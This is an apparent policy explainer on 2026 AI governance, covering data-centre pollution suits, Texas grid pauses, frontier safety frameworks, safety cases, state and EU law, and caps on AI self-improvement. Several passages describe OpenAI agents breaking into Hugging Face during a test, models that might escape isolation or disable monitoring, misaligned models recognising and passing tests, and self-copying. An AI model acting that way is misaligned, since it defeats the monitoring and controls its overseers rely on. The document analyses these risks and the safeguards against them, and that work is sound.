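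By then, the company was doing the same thing on a larger scale across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data centre, Colossus 2. The state's environmental regulator had told xAI that it needed no air permit because the turbines were "mobile" and "temporary", since they sat on trailers and would stay for less than a year. The federal Environmental Protection Agency disagreed in January 2026. The NAACP sued in April over 27 turbines, and the number later grew to 69. The plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP.

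How much the turbines pollute is still in dispute. The NAACP says the plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides and more than 47 tons of cancer-causing formaldehyde a year. No court has ruled on these figures for potential emissions. Myers (2026), in *Study*, cites a newspaper report of a satellite estimate that nitrogen oxides have averaged about 19 times the level expected under the state permit. That would be serious if correct, but the evidence is second-hand.

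In June, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the data centre was vital to national security because the Pentagon uses a version of Grok in military operations. Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* quotes her as finding the national security concerns not "relevant". The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) reports that on 30 October she also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case and held that the turbines were not mobile sources. She has not yet decided whether the company must pay a penalty, and at the time of that ruling she had not decided whether to order the turbines turned off.

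The state regulator replied that the ruling didn't bind it. It had already let some of the turbines run for five months beyond their original year (Mississippi Today, 2026, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*). In November, the state's permit board upheld xAI's permit for 41 permanent turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). The company has agreed to remove its 69 temporary turbines over about a year. By 1 December, Colossus 2 was also connected to the public grid (Skidmore, 2026, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*).

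The law required a permit before construction, but the company still got power from its turbines for more than a year without one. The turbines were easy to see from the air. The rule failed because the regulator read its exception so broadly that it treated a power plant on trailers as a vehicle.

The penalties may also be too small to matter. The company started building on about 30 acres in Southaven without the permits that protect nearby water from construction waste. La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* puts the fine at $25,000 a day and the company's own estimate of the total at up to $6.1 million, or 0.03% of the $20 billion it plans to spend there. The Clean Air Act allows fines of over $120,000 a day for each violation, but a full year at that rate comes to only about $45 million unless the court counts each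 turbine separately. These sums look more like a fee when compared with the value of opening a frontier data centre a year early. An order to switch the turbines off would be a much stronger deterrent, especially if it came within weeks.

### Texas's two pauses

On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility commission and its grid operator, ERCOT, to audit data centres seeking a connection and to approve none until the audit was complete. Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). That is more than five times the state's record demand. Much of the requested demand was speculative, and in September ERCOT put only 66 gigawatts in its top tier of projects.

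The directive covered data centres of every size in ERCOT's queue, but not those already running. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the directive might also not apply in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region or to sites that generate all their own power. ERCOT responded by halting its first group study of large projects and its approvals for switching on data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September, Abbott also paused environmental permits for data centres.

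Only the second pause has clearly ended. Regulators were issuing permits again by 16 November, and some reports took this to mean the whole freeze was over. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause. ERCOT's audit findings are due by 10 December, and the commissioners plan to discuss them a week later. The next governor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January and has promised to prohibit all approvals for data centre construction until the legislature passes a law to protect residents.

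Texas also has more lasting rules. O'Donovan's *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom* describes a 2025 law that lets the grid operator cut power to data centres in an emergency. Its sponsors wanted to prevent a repeat of what happened in the 2021 winter storm, when more than 200 people died and millions lost power while industrial sites stayed on. The law directly addresses the case of the data centre that leaves nearby towns dark on winter evenings. It doesn't limit how much electricity a developer may use, but it affects who loses power when there isn't enough.

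Other rules set what data centres must pay towards the grid. Under a standard contract that the commission's staff proposed in November, a data centre would pay the full cost of the equipment that connects it to the grid and make a non-refundable contribution to transmission equipment. It would also face a minimum charge based on the peak demand in its contract. Ohio's utility commission went further in July 2025, ordering new data centres served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests there then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Most of the requests that disappeared were probably for projects that nobody was going to build, but removing them is useful because a utility might otherwise build lines for them and charge everyone else.

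Some local governments have stopped accepting data centre projects. St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents objected to a proposed data centre. Such bans give a town time to write rules on noise, water and location, but they apply only within its boundary.

### Where the work goes instead

Singapore offers the best evidence of what a local ban does. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019, which pushed a lot of construction elsewhere. Over the next few years, Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, became one of Asia's busiest places to build them. When Singapore reopened applications in 2022, it required high energy efficiency, which made its new data centres less wasteful.

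Something similar may be happening in Texas. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advises developers in a hurry to consider routes that avoid ERCOT's process. The plans for SpaceX's site near Brownsville include 35 gas turbines with a capacity of 748 megawatts, according to TechRadar's *SpaceX plans massive $24 billion gas-powered Texas data center* (2026), and the state issued an air permit within days of lifting its pause on them. Jagran quotes the head of a generator supplier as saying that Arkansas, Oklahoma and West Virginia would gladly take projects that Texas turned away. He sells to these projects, so he has reason to warn against strict rules, but his prediction is plausible.

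A limit on grid connections therefore protects other customers' electricity but encourages developers to burn gas near homes. While both of Abbott's pauses were in force, developers couldn't avoid the pause on grid connections by building a new gas plant, because the permit pause blocked it. Ending only the permit pause made this possible again. A state that wants to reduce the total burden has to limit air pollution and grid use at the same time.

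Moving a data centre can be a good result if the aim is to reduce its burden on the public, because a site with spare power and few neighbours imposes less on others. If the aim is to prevent a dangerous model, moving the work achieves nothing, because the model will be just as dangerous wherever the company trains it. A cap on water use can therefore be set separately for each river, but a cap on training needs to cover every country that could host a large run.

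Caps may also push developers towards more efficient methods. DeepSeek trained V3 under American export controls that restricted which chips it could buy, and it put great effort into using its chips well. But developers with plenty of chips were improving their methods too, so nobody knows how much of DeepSeek's progress came from scarcity. Greater efficiency reduces the public burden as long as developers don't use the savings to train more. But if a cap is meant to limit danger, encouraging efficiency research partly undermines it, because developers can then build more capable models without exceeding the cap.

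Limits on electricity are a poor substitute for limits on training. An H100 draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A thousand of these chips could reach the amount of training the treaty bans in 29 days, using about as much electricity as 100 American homes use in a year, which is too little for a grid operator to notice. A data centre just under ERCOT's 75-megawatt threshold could power nearly 50,000 of them and complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. A ban on large training runs also wouldn't close the biggest data centres, because companies could use them to run existing models for customers.

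## When must a model be held back?

A cap on computing power stops every large training run, including the ones that would have produced harmless models. Developers could instead find out what each model can do and hold back only the dangerous ones. Anthropic promised to do this in 2023, in the first version of its safety framework, and other frontier developers published similar frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among the laws that build on these frameworks.

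### How a safety framework works

The developer first names a danger and describes how a model could cause it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research. To qualify, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to cause with the tools available in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An earlier version also covered persuasion, which OpenAI later decided didn't meet these criteria.

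The developer then sets a capability threshold for each danger and tests whether the model has reached it. OpenAI's testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools, since an attacker would also try to get around refusals. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding ways to improve a model's performance after its release. Anthropic's first policy allowed for this with a safety margin, measured as a sixfold increase in computing power, between a model that passed its tests and one that might be dangerous. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of testing wasn't good enough to determine how large the margin should be.

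Testing also gets harder as models approach a threshold. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

When a model crosses a threshold, its developer must have safeguards in place. Some protect against misuse by users, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, watching for misuse and limiting who gets access. Others protect against the model itself, by isolating it and monitoring what it does. Still others protect its weights from theft. If the safeguards aren't good enough, the developer withholds the model from release or, for the most dangerous abilities, stops training it.

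Whether a model must be held back then depends on what counts as a good enough safeguard. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its staff set a target for each safeguard in each case, but the framework contains no figure for the risk that may remain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted soon after the 2025 version appeared, welcomes the attention to models that misbehave inside the company but objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so OpenAI isn't committing itself to much. The criticism is fair, because a promise to minimise risk "sufficiently" is hard to break unless it includes a measurable limit, such as letting through no more than one dangerous request in 10,000.

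### From High to Critical: the case of cyberattack

OpenAI has two thresholds for cyberattack capability, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for example by running a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from only a broad goal.

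OpenAI may train a High model but not release it without safeguards against misuse. It also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it internally on a large scale. Its reason is that a model skilled at hacking might break out of its isolation or disable the monitoring, and OpenAI relies on both to control every other danger. OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards and security standards the model requires.

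OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyberattack in February 2026, as a precaution, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached Critical.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. Some training and testing of Astra could continue because it already met the tightened controls.

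OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Automated classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it generates. They pass anything suspicious to other automated systems, which examine what the model did and why. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

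The 30-minute deadline is better than most of the framework's rules because an inspector could check it against a log. It also rightly requires work to stop unless someone shows that the alert is false. But an agent can do a lot of damage in an hour, so the deadline makes sense only if the isolation holds in the meantime.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the first of the company's models to reach that level, and set out the safeguards that the designation requires. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full hacking abilities.

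The threshold made a difference, since OpenAI delayed work and restricted the release. But the company itself decided when the model had crossed the threshold, which safeguards would be enough and whether it had them. In April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the document in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, and the September announcement linked to the 2025 version. OpenAI therefore wrote the standard for a Critical model when it already had one and was about to release it. A company has the most reason to set a standard it can meet at that point.

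### Three frameworks compared

Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It works much like OpenAI's framework. It sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and further levels for models that might undermine human control.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, describes what a developer should be able to argue convincingly about the remaining risk, rather than listing the safeguards that future models will need, as it once did. It has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for models trusted with enough access to commit serious sabotage, and one for the automation of research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic's own models have broken into other organisations' systems.

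| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a halt | A model that can automate AI research, if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its rivals have strong safeguards | High: no release without safeguards. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has set standards | A critical capability level without an adequate safety case: no general release |
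| Is training covered? | Yes, under the same two conditions | Yes, at Critical; security rules start at High | Security rules apply; a pause is an option |
| Is internal deployment covered? | Yes, mainly through published risk analyses | Yes, for large-scale use of models that are High in cyberattack, and for all Critical models | Yes, for large-scale use of models that reach the levels for AI research |
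| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | Google's internal councils |
| Main exception | No duty to delay if a close rival lacks strong safeguards | Weaker safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them | Some protections may depend on other developers adopting them |

All three companies let insiders make the decision. Anthropic has the most elaborate checks on those insiders. At least 200 employees see the full text of each report on its models' risks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in how the company is run, must approve a report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals posing similar risks. Outside experts must review any heavily redacted report on a model that can automate AI research. But these experts can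 only comment, and the model may already be in use by the end of the 30 days they have to do so.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a separate review before a model is deployed internally. But if Anthropic finds that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so outsiders may not learn of the risks until a month after the company does.

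Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research shows how hard it is to write even a precise rule. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the rate of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain.

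In July, Anthropic clarified that the actual rate of progress must double. If automation only made up for other things that were slowing AI down, the threshold wouldn't be crossed. In November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would without help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Under the July wording, even a full doubling on METR's measure wouldn't be enough by itself. Anthropic has a reasonable argument for this wording, since it wants to detect progress that speeds up further progress. But a company could depend on AI for half of its progress, and find it very hard to do without, before the rule applied.

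### The competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a developer relax a limit if rivals go ahead without it. OpenAI's clause applies if another frontier developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area, but it must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

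Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, whatever its rivals did. The company abandoned that pledge in February 2026, citing competition. It now commits to delay in two situations, both involving a model that can automate AI research. If Anthropic has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make such an argument, it will delay until it can "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors".

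If two companies are instead about equally advanced and one of them is careless, neither situation applies, so Anthropic has no duty to delay, although people worry most about this kind of race. Any company is free to pause without a policy. Anthropic stresses that it keeps this freedom and would "strongly consider" pausing. It used that freedom in November, when it postponed the pre-training of its next model.

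The two companies also treat uncertainty about their rivals in opposite ways. OpenAI must confirm that a rival is careless before it may lower its safeguards, so it has to keep them when the facts are unclear. Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has good evidence about its rivals. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies, and this will probably be the usual case because rivals keep their unreleased models secret.

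OpenAI's clause also has a weakness. If several companies each keep their safeguards slightly better than the worst company's, and the worst keep getting worse, they can all weaken their safeguards without breaking their promises. The requirement not to raise the overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI also judges whether it has met that requirement.

Google DeepMind's reasoning is similar to Anthropic's. It regards some protections as recommendations to the whole industry, because securing one company's model does little good if thieves can steal an equally dangerous one from another company. This argument holds for protection against theft, but much less for protection against a model escaping from its own developer, where each company's safeguards prevent an accident that would otherwise happen.

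### Safety cases

Threshold tests mostly check for dangers that someone has anticipated. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a broader condition, that a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated activity. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs have written safety cases for decades.

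A safety case starts from a single claim, for example that a model won't reach the open internet during a training run. The developer divides this into smaller claims: that the network has no working route out, that the monitoring would catch an attempt to make one, and that someone would stop the run in time. Each needs its own evidence, perhaps a record of hired attackers who tried to get out and failed. A reviewer can then look for the weakest claim, or for a route that the developer forgot. A reviewer can't do this with a checklist, because a developer can tick every box without showing that the boxes cover the danger.

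OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff should operate a run, and how to investigate model misbehaviour. The company calls safety cases a "north star" but admits that making them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, since new abilities keep emerging. It is still working on a framework for applying them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections for three stages: isolation during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and defences against misuse after release. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so covering research and internal deployment is a clear improvement on rules that apply mainly at release.

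But the September proposal, which calls for a safety case for reinforcement learning, leaves out most of the details needed to check compliance. It doesn't specify how strong the argument must be or who may reject it. It also doesn't cover pre-training, which could go ahead without a safety case.

Anthropic's August report is organised much like a safety case. It defends eight claims to support the conclusion that the company's models won't cause a catastrophe through hidden aims of their own. The third claim is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in every context is "very unlikely". The sixth is that if such misalignment did exist, Anthropic would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe. Much of the argument therefore depends on the third claim, which shows how a safety case can be vulnerable to an error in one claim.

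Anthropic supports that claim with four kinds of evidence, none of which is as strong as the conclusion. For example, it judges hidden misalignment unlikely given its experience with earlier models, and somewhat unlikely given how it trained these ones. Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose a developer initially puts the chance that its model is misaligned at 20%, and the model passes three tests, each of which an aligned model is twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one. If the tests are independent, the chance falls to 3%. But if a misaligned model can recognise when it is being tested, and passes all three for that reason, they count as only one test and the chance falls only to 11%. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

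A safety case for an AI model needs a reviewer who is free to reject it. Other industries have learned to distrust safety cases written by people who already believe the system is safe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found it full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. A frontier developer that has already paid for its chips and announced its model is under at least as much pressure to conclude that the model is safe.

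### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act is the only one of the four main laws on frontier models that lets a public authority take a model off the market. Its duties for models with systemic risk began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

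This power has little effect on training. The Act applies to models that a developer puts on the EU market, and generally doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally. The Commission could keep GPT-6 Astra from European customers but couldn't stop an American company from using such a model in California to build the next one.

The American state laws don't let anyone block a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must follow a published framework, report on each new model when they release it, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation,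 less than the $1.7 million it would cost to rent the chips for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the law's threshold.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that removed this prohibition. The final text takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's law, but gives companies just 72 hours to report an incident, allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

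Illinois's SB 315 adds an outside audit of whether a company follows its own framework. This addresses one of the main weaknesses of SB 53, which relies heavily on what developers choose to report. An auditor can reveal a broken promise, but can't stop a release or make the company promise more.

| Law | What it requires | Can anyone block a model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Yes, on the EU market |
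| California SB 53 | Publishing and following a framework, incident reports | No |
| New York RAISE Act, final text | Much the same, with faster reports and a dedicated office | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent audit as well as disclosure | No |

A law that makes companies keep their promises also gives them a reason to promise less. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to meet the legal requirements and explained that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53 in a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complains that this compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, Anthropic's most important commitments remain voluntary, and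 California can enforce only the weaker ones. A legislature could avoid this by writing the minimum content of these documents into the law.

Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal bill among congressional offices. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, with support from an independent evaluator. That would go further than any state law. But the government would have to persuade a judge that the model was too dangerous, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show that it is safe enough. Calvin thinks the draft sets an enormously high bar for the government.

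The bill would also override parts of state law, which Cimino says should happen only narrowly and in return for a very strong national standard. thezvi replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft did not offer such a standard. Anthropic plans to revise the wording to make clear that states keep an important role. The trade could still be worthwhile, since the state laws it would displace can't block anything. But that would require the government to be able to win such a case before the model had been in use for months.

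### Banning uses outright

The rules described so far allow a dangerous model once its safeguards are good enough, but Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, mostly regardless of how well the system works. Since February 2025, nobody in the EU may use AI to score people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, to predict crimes purely from someone's personality or profile, or to build facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet. Employers and schools may not use it to read people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

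From 2 December 2026, the EU also bans AI systems intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or any sexual images of children. Under this ban, a company may sell a general image generator only with reasonable measures to prevent people from using it to make such images.

Breaking Article 5 can cost a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for neglecting a systemic risk. This is partly because a banned use is much easier to prove. An inspector doesn't need to estimate any probabilities to establish that an employer installed software to read its workers' faces. But these bans don't hold back a model, because a developer may train and sell one however capable it is, as long as nobody markets it or uses it for a forbidden purpose. Article 5 therefore can't replace rules about what a model can do.

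The Global Call for AI Red Lines would extend outright bans to the gravest dangers of AI worldwide. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that the rules prohibit whatever its benefits. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the call at the United Nations in September 2025, with the backing of more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations. It asks governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It leaves the exact list to them, but the organisers' examples include AI control of nuclear weapons, AI that passes itself off as human, and systems that copy themselves without permission.

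Governments haven't reached such an agreement, and with the deadline weeks away, they have no realistic prospect of doing so. The UN has created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments, but neither can prohibit anything. Trump has rejected international control of AI. The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds, but it wouldn't commit either government to preventing a disaster.

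Opponents object that red lines are too vague to enforce. Almost everyone can agree, for example, that AI must remain under human control, because each person can decide what control means. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and three colleagues proposed tests for red lines in a 2025 article for the World Economic Forum. The prohibited behaviour should be well defined, measurable and obviously unacceptable to most people, and the prohibition should apply everywhere.

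One proposal would forbid AI systems to copy themselves without permission. Most people would accept this rule and it could apply anywhere, but its wording isn't yet clear enough. Companies' computers make automatic backups every night, and two inspectors could disagree about whether a model that started one had copied itself. A clearer rule would forbid a model to send its weights to any computer that isn't on a list approved by its developer. Inspectors could check that against network logs. This rule covers less, though, because it wouldn't stop a model from training an equally dangerous successor on someone else's machines. Negotiators could prohibit that separately, so the vague wording is mostly a reason to keep drafting the rule.

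The capability thresholds in company frameworks are also vague. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" well-defended systems without giving a number. A developer can use a vague threshold if someone is responsible for deciding each case. A treaty needs more precise wording, because rival governments are unlikely to trust each other's judgement.

Clear wording alone doesn't prevent the first violation of a rule. If a rule forbids AI systems to break into other people's computers, a regulator could punish the developer after a break-in, but for the worst dangers that would be too late. Russell therefore wants developers to show before release that their systems won't cross a red line. Nobody can yet prove this for a large language model, so a developer would have to argue from tests, isolation and monitoring, as in a safety case. The ban then becomes a condition for release, and someone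 still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

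## Can the capability of AI, or the speed of its development, be capped?

A developer needs weeks or months to gather evidence that a model is safe, and reviewers need more time to check it. They may not get that time if AI models take over building their successors. Amodei therefore proposes restricting how soon each model can help build the next one. Altman and Brockman want to limit how capable models may become, and the bill from Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence.

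### Recursive self-improvement

Full recursive self-improvement would involve no people. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI had not reached this stage and was not certain to, but could reach it sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

The worry is that each AI model could speed up the development of the next. Suppose a developer takes 120 days to build a model, and each new model cuts the time needed for the next by a third. The second model takes 80 days, the third 53 and the fourth 36. The developer would finish the tenth model on day 354, and the total would never exceed 360 days, however many models followed. Safety researchers would have had months to study the early models, but the developer would build the tenth in about three days. A flaw in one model could pass to several later ones before anyone found it.

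Training runs need time on physical chips, so something would interrupt this series long before it reached its limit. The loop may also never start. If good ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, each model will take longer to develop than the last.

### How much faster Anthropic is moving

The best evidence on how far AI is already speeding up its own development comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and about 15 interviews with staff. METR found that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI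 in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's less precise overall judgement that the pace has about doubled. METR adds that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the change. It attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, though CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* stresses how uncertain that share is. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then without AI Anthropic would now be working at about 1.2 times its old pace, and AI makes it about 1.6 times as fast as that. Headlines about models improving "nearly twice as fast with help from AI" don't distinguish the total speedup over Anthropic's old pace from the part due to AI.

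Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already objected to the sample size and framing of a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research.

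A twelvefold gain for individuals can produce a much smaller gain for the company. If half of a 100-day project is work that AI speeds up 12 times, and the other half is waiting for experiments to finish, the project would still take about 54 days, only 1.8 times as fast. The pace could therefore rise sharply if Anthropic found a way to shorten the experiments.

METR's estimate could be wrong in either direction. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, automating more of the research could speed it up further. METR saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that finding and changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study. AI can't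 yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep the details from competitors, but a weaker one for keeping them from a regulator.

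Anthropic's own estimates were lower. In September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical report on the model, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. None of these central estimates reaches the threshold in Anthropic's safety framework, which is a doubling. But METR's interval extends well above two, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has probably already crossed the threshold. McCandlish promised a separate report on where Anthropic stands.

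A law could in theory cap the pace of progress directly, for example at its rate before October 2025. But after 11 weeks inside the company, METR still couldn't narrow its estimate of the acceleration to less than a range of 1.3 to 3, so a developer accused of going too fast could nearly always defend a lower estimate. Monitoring public releases wouldn't help much, because the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. A wait of a fixed number of days is much easier to enforce.

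### The waiting period

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 14-day wait begins when it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier" and covers only research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research can continue, as it could during the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require. According to The Straits Times, he says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

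How much a waiting period slows development depends on how long each research cycle takes. Suppose each new model does the research that leads to the next, and the work takes 30 days. With no wait, the developer completes about 12 cycles a year (365/30). A 14-day wait lengthens each cycle to 44 days and reduces the number to about 8.

| Length of a research cycle | Cycles a year with no wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
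|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 5 | 4 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

A 14-day wait cuts the number of cycles by two-thirds when each takes a week, but by only a tenth when each takes 120 days. The rule therefore restricts research little while it is slow, and much more if it becomes very fast. Even if AI could design and train a successor instantly, a developer could produce at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait.

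In the earlier example, where each model cuts the time for the next by a third, a 14-day wait would allow only four new models in the first 360 days, and a wait of 60 or 90 days would allow two. So Amodei is right that a short wait can prevent the most extreme kind of runaway. But a 14-day wait could still eventually allow up to 26 generations a year, far more than anyone could study properly.

Anthropic's current cycles seem to fall between the two lower rows of the table. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. If new models come about 45 days apart, a 14-day wait would cut the yearly number from eight to about six, and a 60-day wait to between three and four. The actual effect would probably be smaller, since Anthropic may have developed the three models partly in parallel.

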